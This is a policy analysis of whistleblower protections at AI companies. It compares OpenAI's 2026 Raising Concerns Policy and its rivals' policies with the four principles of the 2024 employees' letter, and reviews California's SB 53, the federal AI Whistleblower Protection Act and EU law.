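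AIWI's case collection, *AI and tech whistleblowers stories*, provides some evidence from technology companies. AIWI looked at more than 70 cases and published 22 in the collection, which was last updated in March 2026. Six involve named people, including the letter's signatories and the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. The other 16 involve anonymous insiders who spoke to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI relied on public sources and invited the named whistleblowers to comment, but did not contact the companies.

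When AIWI announced the collection, it said that internal channels "were attempted first" across the six named cases, but its own listings show this for only four. They record Haugen and the letter's signatories as going straight to regulators and the public. The collection also can't show how often internal reporting works, because it includes only cases that became public and would miss any concern a company quietly resolved.

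Some whistleblower advocates advise against using internal channels. *Whistleblowers Should Avoid Internal Reporting Channels*, from the US nonprofit National Whistleblower Center, warns that these channels exist to benefit the company. Even when a hotline promises anonymity, the company may be able to identify the person from the complaint's contents. The center points out that, by contrast, nearly all US whistleblower laws forbid retaliation against people who report to law enforcement in good faith, and some offer rewards. *Reporting internally to corporate compliance programs*, from Whistleblower Network News, goes further, warning that an internal report "will almost certainly result in retaliation and cover up attempts".

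AIWI itself cites a figure that supports this advice. Its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. Most whistleblowers start inside the company, so most of the cases would involve such people even if every route were equally risky. But 95% is well above the three-quarters of whistleblowers who start there, though the two figures describe different groups. It also makes sense that internal reporting would be more dangerous, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

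The National Whistleblower Center nevertheless supports Publish Your Policies. These positions are compatible because employees can better judge the risks of an internal channel if they and their lawyers can read the policy. AIWI expects people to report internally but recommends getting legal and expert guidance "even before raising anything internally".

The Center's advice works best for someone who has evidence of a crime and a regulator to take it to. Many of the dangers described in the letter were not illegal, and none of AIWI's survey respondents trusted a government to understand their concern. For an employee in that position, avoiding internal channels may mean telling nobody, or going to the press with little legal protection. Seeing a lawyer first makes sense whether or not the employee then reports internally.

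Koch gave an example of how much the wording of an internal complaint can matter. A Google employee who raised concerns about research misconduct used the word "fraud" in some emails to superiors. Google dismissed the employee, but the word later helped the employee claim whistleblower protection, because it suggested they had reason to believe a crime had occurred. The case ended in a settlement. The employee had not planned any of this, and found a suitable lawyer only because a friend happened to know one.

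The advice to see a lawyer first is hard to follow, because people often don't realise they are becoming whistleblowers. As Koch described it, an employee mentions a worry, their manager disagrees, and the employee takes it one level higher. The employee sees this as ordinary work, but the manager may already resent it, and the employee's next performance review may suffer.

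## How far have companies and lawmakers met the letter's four demands?

OpenAI has come closest to meeting the second principle, an anonymous way to report concerns, although its process does not include an independent organisation. It has not accepted the fourth, which would let staff disclose confidential information publicly when other routes fail. Lawmakers have started to protect people who report dangers even when no law has been broken. But California's protection covers only catastrophic risks, and a broader federal bill was still before Congress in August 2026.

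### OpenAI's policy and the four principles

OpenAI opened its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, about two months before the letter. It published its whistleblowing policy that October. AIWI's case study also gives April as the policy's date, probably because the hotline opened then. The current version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), is dated 12 January 2026.

OpenAI now treats "AI Safety Concerns" as a separate category from misconduct. It covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, so an employee doesn't have to identify a broken law. This addresses the signatories' complaint about ordinary whistleblower protections, but only within OpenAI's own rules.

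The policy adds little to what OpenAI promised in 2024 about criticism and equity, the subject of the first principle. Its main text doesn't commit OpenAI to avoiding nondisparagement agreements in future. OpenAI defines retaliation as "any adverse action" against someone for using their rights under the policy, and gives examples such as dismissal, demotion and harassment. Cancelling equity or excluding someone from a share sale could count, but OpenAI mentions neither. The policy applies to people who currently work for OpenAI or provide services to it. Former employees, whom the exit agreements silenced, appear only in an appendix for the European Union.

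OpenAI has done more about anonymous reporting. Its Compliance team, which runs the Integrity Line, can exchange messages with people who report anonymously, and the company says it cannot use metadata to identify them. Staff may also go to outside authorities, including Congress and California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. The 2024 SEC complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required employees to get the company's consent before giving federal authorities confidential information.

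But Saunders wanted a concern to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation at the same time. At OpenAI, Compliance reviews a safety concern with "relevant subject matter experts" and decides whether to pass it on to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, so the committee may never see it. OpenAI also offers no independent expert body.

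The third principle would let staff discuss their concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. OpenAI encourages debate inside the company, but its policy lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, "including media leaks", as misconduct. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) says it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. The policy is stricter than that, because an employee who told a journalist that managers had dismissed a safety problem in a meeting might break the rules without revealing a trade secret.

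A written policy is also poor evidence of a company's culture. Sayidali and colleagues point out that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. It is not clear from the public evidence why she was fired.

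The fourth principle asks companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclose confidential information after other processes have failed. OpenAI makes no such general promise. It justifies its ban on revealing trade secrets by citing the technology's importance to US national security, which resembles Achiam's argument that such disclosures could be dangerous. The EU appendix comes closer to the principle, acknowledging that the law may protect people who go public if authorities or the company failed to act in time, or if the danger is imminent. But European law already gives people these rights, and OpenAI does not extend them to staff elsewhere.

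### An example: safety testing cut short

CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton University, mentions OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni as a concern that employees took to the press. Suppose an OpenAI employee in California now thinks the company has cut a new model's safety testing too short to meet a launch date, but has broken no law. Under the 2026 policy, her case could go as follows:

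1. She raises the problem with her team. OpenAI lists gaps in "red-teaming", or deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses, among its examples of safety concerns. The policy therefore forbids retaliation if she acts in good faith.
2. Her managers disagree, so she reports anonymously through the Integrity Line. Compliance and its chosen experts check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation.
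3. Compliance finds that senior managers knew about the shorter testing and accepted the risk. It can close the case without deciding whether the testing was adequate.
4. Compliance tells her that the review is over. The policy gives her no right of appeal and no direct route to the board committee.
5. She can still write to Congress or the attorney general, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate. But if she gives a journalist the internal testing schedule, OpenAI can treat that as misconduct.

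Under the letter's principles, independent experts would have seen her concern at the second step. If the earlier processes had failed, she could have gone to the journalist as the last step without retaliation, provided she revealed no more than necessary.

She would also find it hard to tell when the process had failed, because OpenAI sets no deadlines for acknowledging safety concerns or giving updates on them. For misconduct reports, it aims to send an acknowledgment within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. She would be better off if managers had intentionally broken an OpenAI safety policy, because the company treats that as misconduct and investigates it.

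### AIWI's assessment

AIWI reviewed the 2024 version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy with outside experts, including Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who led work on the international standard for whistleblowing systems. It sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership and discussed them with the company. OpenAI then replaced the three-page policy with a 13-page one. In a preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (27 January 2026), AIWI found that the company had wholly or partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical.

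The three critical improvements were the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns, and deadlines for replying to people who file reports. AIWI said the first two only partly addressed its criticisms. The deadlines are in the section on misconduct, so they do little to help the employee in the example.

AIWI's influence on these changes is unclear. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already started a revision before receiving the findings, and neither organization has published evidence of which changes, if any, came from AIWI's advice.

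Several of the gaps AIWI found would matter to someone deciding whether to trust the process:

- OpenAI does not make clear whether employees could enforce its promise not to retaliate in court, beyond the rights they already have by law.
- It does not explain how independent Compliance is from the legal department, the personnel department and senior executives.
- Only the EU appendix requires a person's consent before the company shares information that could identify them.
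- OpenAI publishes no figures on how the system performs, and the policy does not commit it to reporting them to the board.

AIWI still considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive published by any leading AI company, though most of OpenAI's competitors had published no full policy.

### How do other companies compare?

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compares companies' whistleblowing policies. The institute scored each company out of 10 on 29 measures, based on public documents and survey answers from the companies, with evidence up to 3 June. Two measures closely match demands in the letter. One is whether a company states that confidentiality and nondisparagement agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. The other is whether it protects responsible disclosure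 to the media when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

| Company | Published whistleblowing policy | Exception to silencing agreements | Protection for media disclosure | Average for whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework | 9 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No, but Google's code of conduct is public | 9 | 10 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 | 5 | 5.4 |
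| Meta | No, but its harassment policy is public | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Google's full marks for protecting disclosures to the media are surprising, since such protection is close to the letter's most contentious demand. The institute based Google's scores on the company's survey answers, which employees' lawyers and other outsiders cannot check against a published policy.

Individual scores may also be unreliable. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes such a system. It gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI found no separate process for them.

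Anthropic had used nondisparagement terms in its severance agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June. People who had signed these terms were free to disclose that. AIWI reports that Anthropic said it would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. The removals began three days before the letter appeared, so the letter cannot have prompted them, but the news about OpenAI's agreements may have.

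Meta, by contrast, began emergency arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, over a nondisparagement agreement she signed when she left. The resulting order bars her from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute. The letter's first principle covers only risk-related criticism, so Meta could argue that parts of her book fall outside it. Even so, an employee with a similar contract has good reason to think Meta would enforce it.

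Meta told the institute it was developing a process for staff to report catastrophic AI risks, anonymously if they wish. Reports would go to its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk, so the channel would still be internal. xAI has said its employees can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, but it has not published a policy.

### California: protection for catastrophic risks

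*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, uses a hypothetical case to illustrate the gap in legal protection that the signatories complained about. A company releases a model even though tests show that it can help someone make biological weapons once they get around its safeguards. If the release broke no law, California's general whistleblower statute would not protect an employee who told the government about it.

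An employee is in a worse position if the information includes trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

California narrowed the gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025. It protects covered employees who tell authorities that a company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. In a letter opposing federal plans to override state AI laws, Transparency International U.S. (2025) praised California for protecting people who report catastrophic risks even when no specific law has been broken.

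SB 53 also makes part of the second principle law. Developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who reported. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy contained the main protections the act requires, but did not commit the company to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or annual notices to staff about their rights. OpenAI may do these things in practice.

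The protection for legal but dangerous conduct is narrow. According to a summary by Sayidali and colleagues, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The act's "covered employees" are those responsible for dealing with critical safety risks. In the earlier example, a safety tester would probably qualify, but a product engineer who learned about the shortened tests might not. Even the tester would need to connect the missing tests to a possible catastrophe, which is difficult when the tests that could have revealed the danger were never run.

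LawAI made a similar criticism of an early draft, which set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. It pointed out that an employee could know about a very serious risk that fell below that threshold. Lawmakers lowered the threshold, but the problem remains for smaller or less certain dangers.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, who report violations of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum level of casualties or damage for such a danger. *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, a commentary on the labour law blog OnLabor, considers the bill better than California's act because it would protect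 more people and more kinds of disclosure.

The tester in the example would therefore have a better chance of protection. She would need to reasonably believe that releasing the model posed a substantial and specific danger, and she could report that danger internally, to a regulator or to Congress. If OpenAI punished her, she would only have to show that her report contributed to its decision.

But the bill refers to a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, an unusual phrase that could undermine her case. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend deleting the phrase, arguing that whistleblowers might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. OpenAI could point to the Compliance review as its response,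 and a court would have to decide whether that was appropriate.

The bill does not meet the fourth principle either, because it does not protect disclosure to the public. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect such disclosure when reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues, who include AIWI's founder Karl Koch, named three further gaps in this bill and related federal proposals:

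- **Silencing agreements.** The bills would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected disclosure. They would not punish it for imposing the agreement in the first place. The SEC can already do this under its own rules, and one case in the 2024 financial year led to an $18 million penalty.
- **Unpaid outsiders.** The bills protect people whom a company pays. They leave out academics and volunteer testers, whose access the company can withdraw if they find something inconvenient.
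- **Equity.** The bills do not expressly forbid companies to take back equity in retaliation. A court might read them that way, or might decide that shares in a private company are too hard to value.

The first and third gaps concern the methods OpenAI used on departing staff. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, a company could still ask departing employees to sign a broad nondisparagement agreement. Koch and his co-authors nevertheless support the bill and think Congress could close each gap with methods it has used in other industries.

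The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still in a Senate committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's page tracking the bill. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.

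### The European Union

European law comes closer to the fourth principle, but only for people who report illegal conduct. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects some public disclosures after internal or official channels have failed, or when there is imminent danger. Under the EU AI Act's timetable, these protections were due to cover reports of violations of the act from 2 August 2026.

An employee could then have a right to go public about a breach of the AI Act. No US law discussed here would give them that right. But if the company had complied with the act and the employee thought its testing was inadequate, the directive would leave much the same gap in protection that the signatories described in 2024.

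### Did the letter influence these laws?

AIWI says the case, meaning the exit agreements and the letter together, "has influenced several pieces of legislation". Its best evidence comes from California. Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts whose report refers to the signatories' demands, and SB 53 builds on that report's recommendations. The reference shows that the state's advisers knew about the letter and considered it relevant.

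California legislators had taken up the idea of protecting whistleblowers before the experts reported, so the state might have protected them anyway. SB 1047, the earlier AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, already included such protections.

The exit agreements are more clearly connected to the federal bill than the letter is. LawAI says the controversy over OpenAI's paperwork helped convince lawmakers that new protections were necessary. Senator Grassley's office also cites his 2024 letter to Altman about the company's agreements as background to the bill. The bill's standard of "substantial and specific danger" comes from a much older law protecting federal employees, though the signatories helped explain why AI workers needed a similar standard by pointing out that much of what worried them was legal.
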